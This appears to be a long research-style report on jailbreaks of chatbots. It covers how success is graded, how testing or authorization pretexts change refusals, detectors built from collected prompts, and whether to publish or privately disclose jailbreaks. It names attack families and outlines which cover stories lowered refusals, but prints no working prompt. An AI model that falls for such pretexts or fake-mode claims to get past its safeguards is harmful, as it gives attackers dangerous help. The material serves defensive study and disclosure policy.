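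In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 60 harmful questions with 11 attack methods and sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o mini. To exclude refusals, they discarded replies that contained an apology. They labeled 330 of the remaining replies by hand, counting a reply as a success only if it showed an understanding of the question and answered it completely. Their accuracy figures imply that 73 of the 330, or 22%, succeeded.

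Existing graders misjudged these answers, either accepting too many or missing most of the successes. The grader from the JailbreakRadar benchmark accepted 305 of the 330 answers, including 72 of the 73 successes. StrongREJECT's grader caught about a quarter of the successes, although Liu and colleagues had found it too generous. A grader modeled on Shen and colleagues' method caught none.

Huang and colleagues ran the method on GPT-4o mini, which didn't exist in 2023, and on answers to mostly different attacks, so that last result doesn't mean that the 2023 success rates were too low. Shen and colleagues also judged success more strictly than many researchers do, but they didn't require the answer to be correct, so some of their successes may have been useless to an attacker. The fall between June and November 2023 is more reliable than either rate alone, because a grader that is somewhat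 too generous or too strict would affect both.

Automated graders can also undercount compliant answers. In the experiment where eight graders scored the same 900 answers, Bin Safi also had people label a sample. They judged 27.1% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B compliant, a figure adjusted for how the sample was drawn, compared with 16.5% for the main automated grader on the same items. Another grader labeled none of the answers from Gemma 3 12B compliant, but still agreed with the main grader on 78% of them because most were refusals.

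Bin Safi recommends publishing two rates, one for answers that aren't refusals and one for answers that comply. The grader that labeled 24.8% of Qwen's answers compliant counted 61.2% as something other than a refusal, so the same answers could be reported as a jailbreak rate of either 25% or 61%.

A useless answer can also reflect a model's limited ability rather than good safety training. Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models couldn't follow complicated prompts. A more capable model that falls for the same prompt is likely to give a better answer.

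### Test and research pretexts on current models

A developer can block Dev Mode v2 without addressing the claim behind it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of claim on recent models in November. It made three requests about each of 50 known software flaws: find and explain the flaw, write a small demonstration that it is real, and turn it into a working attack. It counted requests for explanations and for the less dangerous demonstrations as safe, which gave 73 safe requests and 77 risky ones.

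The researchers made the requests without a pretext, then repeated them under each of four pretexts. The user claimed to be doing a university lab assignment, defending their own company's software, carrying out an authorized penetration test (a break-in that a client has commissioned to find weaknesses), or running a benchmark of the model's abilities. The benchmark pretext is the closest to a fake evaluation prompt, although in this study the claim was true. It also included a request for the model's best effort but, unlike Dev Mode v2, no claim that any rules were suspended.

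The pretexts hardly changed how three of the five models responded, though probably for different reasons. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash almost never refused in the full benchmark of 430 flaws, so a pretext could hardly make it refuse less. GPT-6.1 Sol had refused every request for a demonstration or an attack in that benchmark, and it stayed about as strict when given a pretext. Claude Opus 4.8 had refused many requests but not all, and it also changed little.

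The pretexts affected the other two models in opposite ways. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all the risky requests with or without a pretext, but it helped with only 27 to 37 of the 73 safe ones when given a pretext, compared with 39 when asked plainly. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 42 of the 77 risky requests when asked plainly, but only 16 to 39 when given a pretext. Saebo and colleagues ran each test only once, so the smallest of these changes could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 42 refusals to 16 almost certainly isn't.

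So a claim about testing or authorization can still help the user, but it may also hurt them or do nothing, depending on the model. One reason may be that refusals often come from the companies' filters rather than the model. In the full benchmark, those filters accounted for 99.5% of the refusals recorded for models without public weights, including cases where the service switched to another model. A typed claim can't switch the filters off, but it might change what they screen, for example by leading the model to approach the task differently. That could explain why GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals fell even though most of them came from filters.

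These were short, plausible claims about cybersecurity work that a professional might make honestly. Announcing that a user has switched off the rules is cruder, and the newest models seem to be good at resisting it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on tests in which a user tries to override system or developer instructions. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that it also uses in these tests, so the score may overstate how well the model resists unfamiliar kinds of attack.

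In other tests in 2026, a jailbreak with a safety-research pretext also worked on models from several companies. Its text remains private. Turning on reasoning, so that the model works through the request before answering, cut the jailbreak's success rate on Kimi K2.5 from 99% to 24% but did not protect Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### What experts can still find

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to jailbreak one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) gives the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

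How long a jailbreak takes also depends on the subject of the request. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of requests about biological weapons, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies put most of their effort into the dangers they consider worst. A company can therefore truthfully report that a new model is very hard to jailbreak, even if people post genuine toxic answers from it on social media the same day.

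More capable models aren't automatically safer. Davies compared models' scores on tests of general ability with their resistance to jailbreaks and found an *R*² of 0.097, so ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the improvement to the work companies put into safeguards. Experts could still get past those safeguards in February 2026, when the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

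OpenAI's own figures point to a large improvement since then. In its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may exaggerate the progress because, according to the system card, OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, which were therefore bound to do poorly. But half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra couldn't have done well on them just by memorizing that attacker's style.

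A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and getting past a refusal doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Still, the risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI also tests Astra against attackers who adapt over several messages, and counts a defense as successful only if the model withstands every attempt. OpenAI runs all these jailbreak tests with its production classifiers switched off, so an attacker using the public service would also have to get past the classifiers.

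Those extra layers probably explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did so well in an outside test. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the company's automated tools found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 in July, and estimates that finding one with them would cost more than $14,000. The tools jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI cautions that it tested a representative set of attacks and that a skilled person would do better than its tools. Some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, so a collection can still supply parts for new attacks after its finished prompts have stopped working.

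## How defenders use collections to detect jailbreaks

Publishing a jailbreak also gives it to the people trying to stop it. A company that has the text can look for copies in incoming messages, train its models to refuse it, and use it to test a new detector. If a jailbreak circulates only in a private chat, the company first has to notice someone using it.

### Matching and training on known prompts

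An exact text search would miss a copy with one word changed, so matching systems usually measure similarity. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a store of jailbreaks from public datasets. Their system compares each new prompt with the three stored prompts closest to it in meaning and blocks the new prompt if the match is close enough. It checks the remaining prompts for tactics described in research papers, then checks the chatbot's answer.

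They compared it with three existing defenses. These are the shares of attacks that each one flagged, for Dev Mode v2, for requests encoded in Base64, and for WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks that software composed from real users' tactics:

| Defense | Dev Mode v2 | Base64 | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 0% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 100% | 54% |
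| OpenAI's moderation tool | 40% | 0% | 49% |

A prompt as famous as Dev Mode v2 was almost certainly in GuardrailAgent's store, so the perfect score mainly confirms that matching works on known text. PromptGuard, a small jailbreak detector from Meta, also caught every copy. OpenAI's tool checks for harmful content rather than jailbreaks, which may be why it missed most copies.

A developer can also train the chatbot on published examples. *WildTeaming at Scale*, which introduced the WildJailbreak dataset in 2024, added 200,000 examples from that dataset to the training of a small Llama 2 model. DAN prompts then succeeded 14.0% of the time, compared with 49.7% for a model with a standard training mix. They still succeeded 27.3% of the time against another version, whose training data included the DAN collection and older public safety data. A wide variety of well-made examples was apparently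 more useful than the exact prompts.

Those examples included harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. When trained without any harmless examples, the model refused 54.4% of these look-alikes, compared with 1.6% when trained with them, apparently because it had learned to refuse a style of writing. It also resisted DAN less well, and DAN succeeded 36.7% of the time.

### A detector that retrains itself

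Retraining a small detector is much quicker than retraining a chatbot, so Piet and colleagues tested how well a detector could keep up with new jailbreaks. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to label prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, using correct labels for the first month of their ten-month dataset.

Without updates, this detector's false negative rate, the share of jailbreaks it missed, rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. These figures are for a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. Piet and colleagues attribute the increase to drift. As companies train their chatbots against known jailbreaks, users move on to different ones, which look less and less like the detector's training examples.

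Paying people to label every new prompt would be expensive, so the researchers had the detector label each week's prompts, added them to the training data as if the labels were correct, and trained a new detector for the following week. Over the whole period, the retrained detector missed about 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.2% for the detector trained once, at the same false positive rate. Retraining with correct labels did no better.

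Retraining a detector on its own labels can help it keep up with small changes to known jailbreaks. If someone slightly rewords a jailbreak it already detects, the detector still labels the new version correctly, and the next detector is trained on that wording. This helps the next detector catch a further small change that the original might have missed. But the detector may label a completely new jailbreak harmless, and retraining then teaches the next detector the same mistake.

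Self-training did fail when the researchers gave the detector correct labels for only the first week. It couldn't reach a 0.1% false positive rate. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 3.7% with retraining every two months, compared with 2.0% with no retraining. Correct labels kept the miss rate at 0.3% or lower on every schedule, so incorrect labels caused the failure.

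The dataset probably makes drift look slower than it was, because most of its jailbreaks are simulated uses of the same 76 JailbreakChat prompts. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. An attacker trying to evade it might write a completely different prompt as soon as the old ones stopped working.

### Testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues built a second detector, which they call active monitoring, for jailbreaks that look nothing like earlier ones. It needs no training examples and works in four steps:

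1. Send the prompt to a model and check whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, stop.
2. Have another model separate the jailbreak from its payload and put an empty slot where the payload was.
3. Put ten known harmful requests into the slot, one at a time, and collect the answers. Each request asks for a different kind of harm, and the model normally refuses all ten.
4. Count the different kinds of harm in the answers. If there are at least five, label the prompt a jailbreak.

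The detector counts kinds of harm rather than harmful answers so that single-purpose prompts don't score highly. For example, a prompt containing a long erotic story may lead the model to continue the story whatever request is inserted. That could produce ten harmful answers, but the score would be one because they are all of the same kind. A universal jailbreak makes the model answer the inserted requests, so its score rises with each kind of harm they cover.

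At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, but some of those had failed to draw a harmful answer anyway. The retrained detector was clearly better on familiar material, missing only 0.2% of all attempts at the same false positive rate. Active monitoring also flagged some harmless requests, such as one to shorten the online bio of a self-described amateur shark wrestler.

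Active monitoring did much better than the retrained detector on two automated attacks that were missing from the dataset. Among prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 51% of those made with one method and 79% of those made with the other, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. Active monitoring can catch new types of jailbreak because detection is based on what a prompt makes a model do. The prompt's wording matters only if it disrupts the step that separates out the payload.

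The first step discards most prompts because running ten extra requests for every one would be too expensive. Piet and colleagues suggest that human analysts review what active monitoring finds and add any new jailbreaks to the other detector's training data. The experiment's tests ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, so a jailbreak that worked only on a different model could get through.

### False alarms when jailbreaks are rare

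A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but almost all prompts are harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. The other 999,000 can all cause false alarms. With the retrained detector's results, the numbers would be:

| False positive rate | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms | Share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 998 | 9,990 | 9% |
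| 0.1% | 997 | 999 | 50% |

In general, if *p* is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, *t* the share of jailbreaks caught and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If only 100 of the million prompts were jailbreaks, even the stricter setting would produce about ten false alarms for every jailbreak caught. A company that blocked every flagged prompt would mostly frustrate innocent users, and if it had people review the flagged prompts instead, they would spend most of their time on false alarms.

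Anthropic's two-stage classifiers reduce this problem. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second. Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, including any real attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate with 0.38% for Anthropic's first version, but that figure came from a different test, in which *Constitutional Classifiers* measured the increase in refusals on 5,000 Claude conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own implementation of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the improvement on harmless requests was probably smaller than the comparison with 0.38% suggests. The new system improved more at resisting attacks. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in it about a quarter as often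 per attempt as before.

Other detectors do much worse when they have to keep false alarms low. A detector typically scores each prompt and flags those above a threshold, which the developer chooses using a sample of harmless prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use signals from inside a model. When they set one of these, MTK, to flag 5% of a tidy set of harmless instructions, it flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it was protecting.

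Setting the threshold with real users' prompts mostly fixed this, but the detectors then missed more attacks. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, none caught more than 41.6% of published jailbreaks on average across 12 types of attack. The detectors were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the attackers weren't trying to avoid detection.

Part of the difference between these results and Piet and colleagues' may come from how researchers use collections as tests. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets, 11 of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A detector can do well on such data by learning which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. One model's AUC was 0.996 on a standard test but fell to 0.912 when Fomin kept each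 dataset out of training in turn and tested the model on it.

Piet and colleagues' data could have the same problem. Nearly all their jailbreaks came from prompt collections and all their harmless prompts came from WildChat, so their detector may have partly learned to tell polished prompts from ordinary chat messages. The 54 jailbreaks they found in WildChat would make a fairer but small test.

### Learning from a few new examples

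A defender can respond to a new jailbreak without waiting for hundreds of copies. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave defenses one successful example of each of six types of attack. One type resembles a fake mode because it tells the model to update its behavior and answer with a warning instead of refusing. For each type, another model wrote 1,000 variations on the example with different harmful requests.

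Fine-tuning a detector on these variations reduced the success of similar attacks more than 240-fold, and that of modified versions it hadn't seen more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Automatically written text-matching rules also worked well on close copies, but much less well on the modified versions. These results support learning from a published prompt rather than just blocking its wording.

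Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, uses a similar approach in a commercial product. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the company's staff gather new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, recent papers and security forums. They give the system at least 30 examples of a technique, and it produces about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

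Adding examples of one attack can make a detector worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's reference examples with examples of an attack it kept missing. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the added attack also fell. A company that updates its detector after every new forum post therefore needs to keep testing it on old prompts.

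### Attacks that nobody has collected

Detectors built from known jailbreaks can miss new ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 12% to 50% when they came in one of three disguises it hadn't seen in training. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) studies the related problem of noticing when prompts start coming from an unfamiliar source, so researchers were still working on this in October 2026.

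One argument for blocking known prompts is that many people copy them, and someone who can only copy may give up when the copy fails. Blocking helps less against professional attackers who invent their own scenarios.

Defenders can also look for harmful content instead of jailbreak prompts. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about forbidden subjects, so they may detect a forbidden answer even if the jailbreak is new. Disguising the answer can get it past the classifiers, but this often makes the model less capable. In one test, two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

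Peng and colleagues argue that defenders should accept that some new attacks will succeed and make sure they don't work for long. How well this protects people depends on what the attacker wants. A scammer who needs a chatbot to write thousands of messages loses most of the benefit if the jailbreak stops working after a day, but someone who needs a single dangerous answer may already have it.

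## Publishing a jailbreak or reporting it privately

Someone who finds a new jailbreak can post the full text, report it privately to the companies whose models it works on, or do something in between. For software flaws, security researchers often use coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately, give the developers time to fix it, and then publish. AI companies have adopted only parts of this system, and jailbreaks don't fit it perfectly.

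### Arguments for publishing the full text

Publishing a prompt lets other people check whether it works, which is useful because companies and jailbreakers often disagree. In June 2026, Kovacs reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek that Anthropic had disputed a public claim that someone had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the researcher's examples, and that the others contained only general information from public sources and gave no meaningful help beyond what an attacker could get without the model. Outsiders can't settle a dispute like this from screenshots, but a few independent testers could if they had the prompt, so replication doesn't require publishing it.

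Publicity also puts pressure on companies that ignore private reports. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes an email that Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, sent to SpaceXAI in October 2025. The email reported a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Newer versions of Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, seem much more resistant to this kind of jailbreak, so someone may have read the email. A public post would have been harder to ignore, but it would also have given the jailbreak to anyone who wanted a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper instead publicized the company's lack of a substantive reply, which creates some pressure without releasing the prompt.

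Another argument for publishing is that defenders need the text. Peng and colleagues showed that a detector can learn a lot from a single example of an attack. A private report supplies that example only to whoever receives it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that has arranged for its members to share such information. Academics who build detectors and small companies that run open models don't have that arrangement, and often have only public collections to work from.

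People who favor publishing also point out that attackers may already have the jailbreak. Skilled attackers often do, so secrecy mostly hinders people who can only copy jailbreaks from others. FAR.AI's automated tools found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques, and in 2025 at least two people independently wrote jailbreaks with similar cover stories.

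### Arguments against

The main worry about publishing a jailbreak is that unskilled people will copy it. WildChat's users did copy jailbreaks, but mostly for erotica, and it's hard to argue that this caused a disaster. Current models can do much more for an attacker than GPT-3.5 could, so that experience is less reassuring about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. If the reports are right, dangerous people do learn jailbreaks from others, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether the training material comes from public collections.

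Fixes can also take months, and a published jailbreak stays usable until then. Google gives slow fixes as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both are partly right, since a company can update a detector within a day but needs much longer to retrain the chatbot.

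A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so publishing it to embarrass one company also exposes the others, some of which may not know about it.

Whether publishing reduces harm depends partly on how much faster it gets the jailbreak fixed. Suppose ten people are secretly using a jailbreak, and the company takes 90 days to fix it after a private report. That is 10 × 90 = 900 person-days of use. If publication attracts 500 users and gets the company to fix it in three days, the total is 500 × 3 = 1,500 person-days, which is worse. Publishing reduces the total only if

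*n*₁*t*₁ < *n*₀*t*₀

where *n*₁ and *t*₁ are the number of users and the time to a fix after publication, and *n*₀ and *t*₀ are the same quantities after a private report. In this example, the company would have to fix a published jailbreak in under 1.8 days. The numbers are invented, and person-days are only a crude measure of harm. For a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, the person-days add up across companies, so one company that never fixes it can outweigh quick fixes everywhere else.

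### How similar jailbreaks are to software flaws

A software flaw is usually a coding mistake that a patch can remove without taking away anything users want. Some jailbreaks can't be patched this way, because the same request can help an attacker or a defender. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, reviewed a White House report on a Fable 5 jailbreak at Anthropic's request. She argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the capability would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches (quoted in Willison, 2026).

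LayerX, a security company, told Anthropic about a trick that could help hackers use Claude to steal data. The trick still worked weeks later, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026). Blocking it might have stopped some attacks but could also have stopped companies from using Claude to defend their networks.

This objection is much weaker for a classic fake-mode prompt. Hardly anyone needs Dev Mode v2 for legitimate work, so a company can block it and its near-copies with little disruption to users, though this won't stop prompts that use new cover stories.

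Jailbreaks of hosted models are easier to fix than ordinary software flaws in one respect, because the company can change the model for everyone at once. People have to install a software patch on their own computers, and many don't. Downloadable models are harder to fix than either, because nobody can recall the copies.

Jailbreaks transfer between models, so one jailbreak can affect many companies, as a software flaw can. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated fixes for software flaws across companies since 1988. Transfer between models is therefore a good reason to have a coordinator for jailbreaks rather than abandon coordinated disclosure.

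Publishing a universal jailbreak is closer to releasing a finished attack program than to announcing a software flaw, because the jailbreak's text is itself the tool. A security researcher can describe a software flaw without publishing a program that exploits it, and writing that program takes skill. Someone who copies a universal jailbreak only has to add the request they want the model to answer.

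### VU#667211 and its sequel

CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is a public notice (VU#667211) that treats jailbreaks like software flaws. David Kuszmar reported one of the two jailbreaks, a method called Inception that uses fictional scenarios. It worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which worked on seven of them. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but thought a weakness shared by so many systems made an attack more likely.

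CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. On 25 April it published an outline of both methods without the prompts. The first five companies had 50 days' notice, while X had only 17.

According to the notice, various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. The only statement it includes is from DeepSeek, which called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. DeepSeek said that the model had invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example, so no real information had leaked. The notice accordingly marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, but its description lists DeepSeek among the affected services.

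DeepSeek disputed what to call the problem more than whether it existed. The label matters because Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. If a company classifies a report as a jailbreak rather than a vulnerability, the people who handle vulnerabilities may never look at it.

*How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), a July article for IEEE Spectrum, described jailbreaks that worked on nearly all major models and called for companies to slow deployment. There were seven jailbreaks, according to *Anthropic* (iGuRu.gr, 2026), a Greek news report from December. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both "resolved" after Kuszmar reported them. A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, Kuszmar tried the Inception jailbreak again and the same prompts still worked. (*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical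 hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) dates the debut to 19 November.) Kuszmar said that Anthropic had not answered his reports, and that even the most basic blocklist should have been enough to block the prompts.

This is Kuszmar's account, and the jailbreak may have stopped working for a while, since a company can fix one model and lose the fix in the next. Even so, retesting an old prompt on a new model takes little effort, and 18 months had passed since the CERT/CC notice. The case also strengthens the argument for replication, because hardly anyone else can check whether a jailbreak is "resolved" if only the finder and the company have the prompt.

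### Options between full publication and secrecy

Researchers have mostly been willing to republish prompts already in circulation but have been more careful with new ones. Shen and colleagues released the prompts in JailbreakHub in full, and Piet and colleagues justified documenting old techniques by noting that they were already public. Wei and colleagues, who had designed new attacks, sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing. Their paper described the attacks but omitted the specific prompts for the strongest ones, to make misuse harder while the companies worked on the problem.

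Publishing a description of a jailbreak instead of the prompt protects less as readers, and the models they can ask for help, get better at turning descriptions into working prompts. The person who found the safety-research jailbreak that worked on several companies' models in 2026 worried about this. The published version gives success rates for 23 models and names the general techniques, all of which were already in the literature. It withholds the prompt and the details of which parts contribute most to its success. AI safety institutes and affected companies can request the full version by giving their name, organization and intended use. Publishing even the success rates involves a trade-off, because attackers can use them to choose which models to try first.

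Sharing data only on request works best when someone can verify who is requesting it. Requiring only a stated intended use on a form has the same weakness as a chatbot that accepts a user's claim to be a tester without checking it. Restricting access can still slow casual copying and, unlike a public repository, it leaves a record of who received the prompt.

Delayed release is useful when a company will fix the problem. A fixed deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, as in ordinary coordinated disclosure, but the finder must decide what to do if the deadline passes and the jailbreak still works. CERT/CC partly avoided this decision by never promising to publish the prompts.

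A security company can also keep a collection of jailbreaks for testing. According to 0DIN's *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, the company runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against every new model on release. This makes old jailbreaks useful without circulating them further, but outsiders have to trust a company that sells security services to report the results fairly.

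Pliny the Liberator usually publishes jailbreaks, but withheld a technique in July 2026, citing fear of "more model bans". The US government had prompted Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 the month before. Pliny's stated concern was that people would lose access to models, whereas Wei and colleagues were concerned about misuse. If jailbreakers expect a public finding to get a model banned, some may keep quiet about flaws that the company and its users need to know about.

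### Bounty programmes and their secrecy terms

Private testing has led to fixes. Davies says the UK's AI Security Institute found and reported several attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, then worked with the companies to fix them. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes similar work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with bounty programmes that pay outside researchers. Independent jailbreakers have fewer options than a government institute.

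Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and the companies grade submissions by criteria the researchers can't see. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

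A temporary ban on disclosure makes sense, since nobody should post a working bioweapons jailbreak while the company is still fixing it. A permanent ban is much harder to justify, because it can stop researchers from describing a problem after the danger has passed and may stop them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Some researchers refuse to sign such agreements. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that it would silence participants and leave everyone else with no responsible way to report a jailbreak.

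Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is less restrictive. It requires no NDA, accepts reports from anyone, and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Researchers can also report the same jailbreak to other companies. However, the channel offers no payment and covers only cybersecurity.

Google's alternatives are less convincing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried marking an answer as unsafe with the thumbs-down button and using a form for reporting illegal content. Neither option let them explain the jailbreak rather than the answer it produced, and Google didn't promise to respond to either. Companies may even have a reason not to acknowledge reports, because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them for negligence.

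Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so people like them would probably benefit from better-paid, year-round programmes. The NDA terms they quote are a problem regardless of their personal stake.

### Legal protection and shared reporting

People who test a chatbot's safeguards usually have to break its terms of use, because they are trying to get answers that the company forbids. A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people for doing this in good faith. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduced a proposal by 34 authors that includes a safe harbor, standard report forms, rules of engagement for researchers, and a system for sending each report to everyone it affects. Longpre called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose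 a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

It is hard to tell who is acting in good faith. An attacker whose account is suspended can claim to be a researcher, just as the writer of a fake-mode prompt claims to be running a test. Rules of engagement help because they protect conduct that a company can check, such as reporting the flaw promptly and keeping the harmful answers private. An attacker could follow some of those rules too, but would have to give the company the jailbreak.

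Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, present FLARE-AI, a tool that sends one report to many recipients. They estimate that filling out separate forms for a dozen organizations could take a researcher a day or more. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, and suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report. When it launched in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to accept them. It will save researchers time only if more companies sign up, and it can't make any of them fix a jailbreak.

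Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to check submitters' identities, grade the jailbreaks, alert affected companies and governments together, and help the finders publish after a limited embargo. The companies would fund rewards for the finders. Because the clearinghouse would hold a large store of working jailbreaks, it would be an attractive target for thieves. It would need strong security, and perhaps a policy of deleting prompts it no longer needs.

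### Evidence on misuse and fixes

There is good evidence that people copy published jailbreaks, including the exact matches in WildChat and the public prompt that closely resembled EscapeGPT's hidden instructions. It is much harder to show that publication caused serious harm that wouldn't have happened otherwise. After the public claim about Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and said it found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic was judging its own product and could have missed the most successful attacks.

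The evidence that publication speeds up fixes is mixed. Developer Mode prompts had been public for about nine months when OpenAI released the version of GPT-3.5 that blocked most of the famous jailbreaks in November 2023, so publicity alone didn't guarantee a quick response. Fame may have helped a little, since the November version resisted prompts from the large families slightly better than it resisted obscure ones. Private reporting has also had mixed results. Some companies fixed the safety-research jailbreak after its finder contacted them, while others released new models without addressing it.

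A case involving ordinary software flaws seems more favorable to publishing. Matthews reports that Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, the standard that ChatGPT's real developer mode uses to connect to other programs. Fixes were available for the five flaws the company had identified publicly, but not yet for many of those it had reported privately. Publicity may have prompted the five fixes, but security researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so the fixes may have come first.

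A fairer comparison would follow similar jailbreaks from the day someone reported or published them until they stopped working, and count how many people used them in between. AI companies could do this with their own bounty records and usage logs. Under the current NDAs, researchers who submitted jailbreaks can't publish even their own part of that data without permission.

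## What platforms and governments do about published jailbreaks

The sites that host jailbreak prompts have left many of them up. All 1,405 jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' repository were still on GitHub in mid-2026. Pliny the Liberator keeps a public collection there too, and Reddit has had a forum for jailbreaks since 2023.

It's harder to tell how much hosts remove, because a deleted post usually leaves nothing to count. Moderators also can't tell what a prompt is for from its text alone. A prompt that gets a forbidden answer from a chatbot may also be in a database that a detector compares new messages with. A site that deleted every jailbreak would remove material that defenders use, while copies survived elsewhere.

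AI companies have more control than hosts, because they run the models and decide who gets an account.

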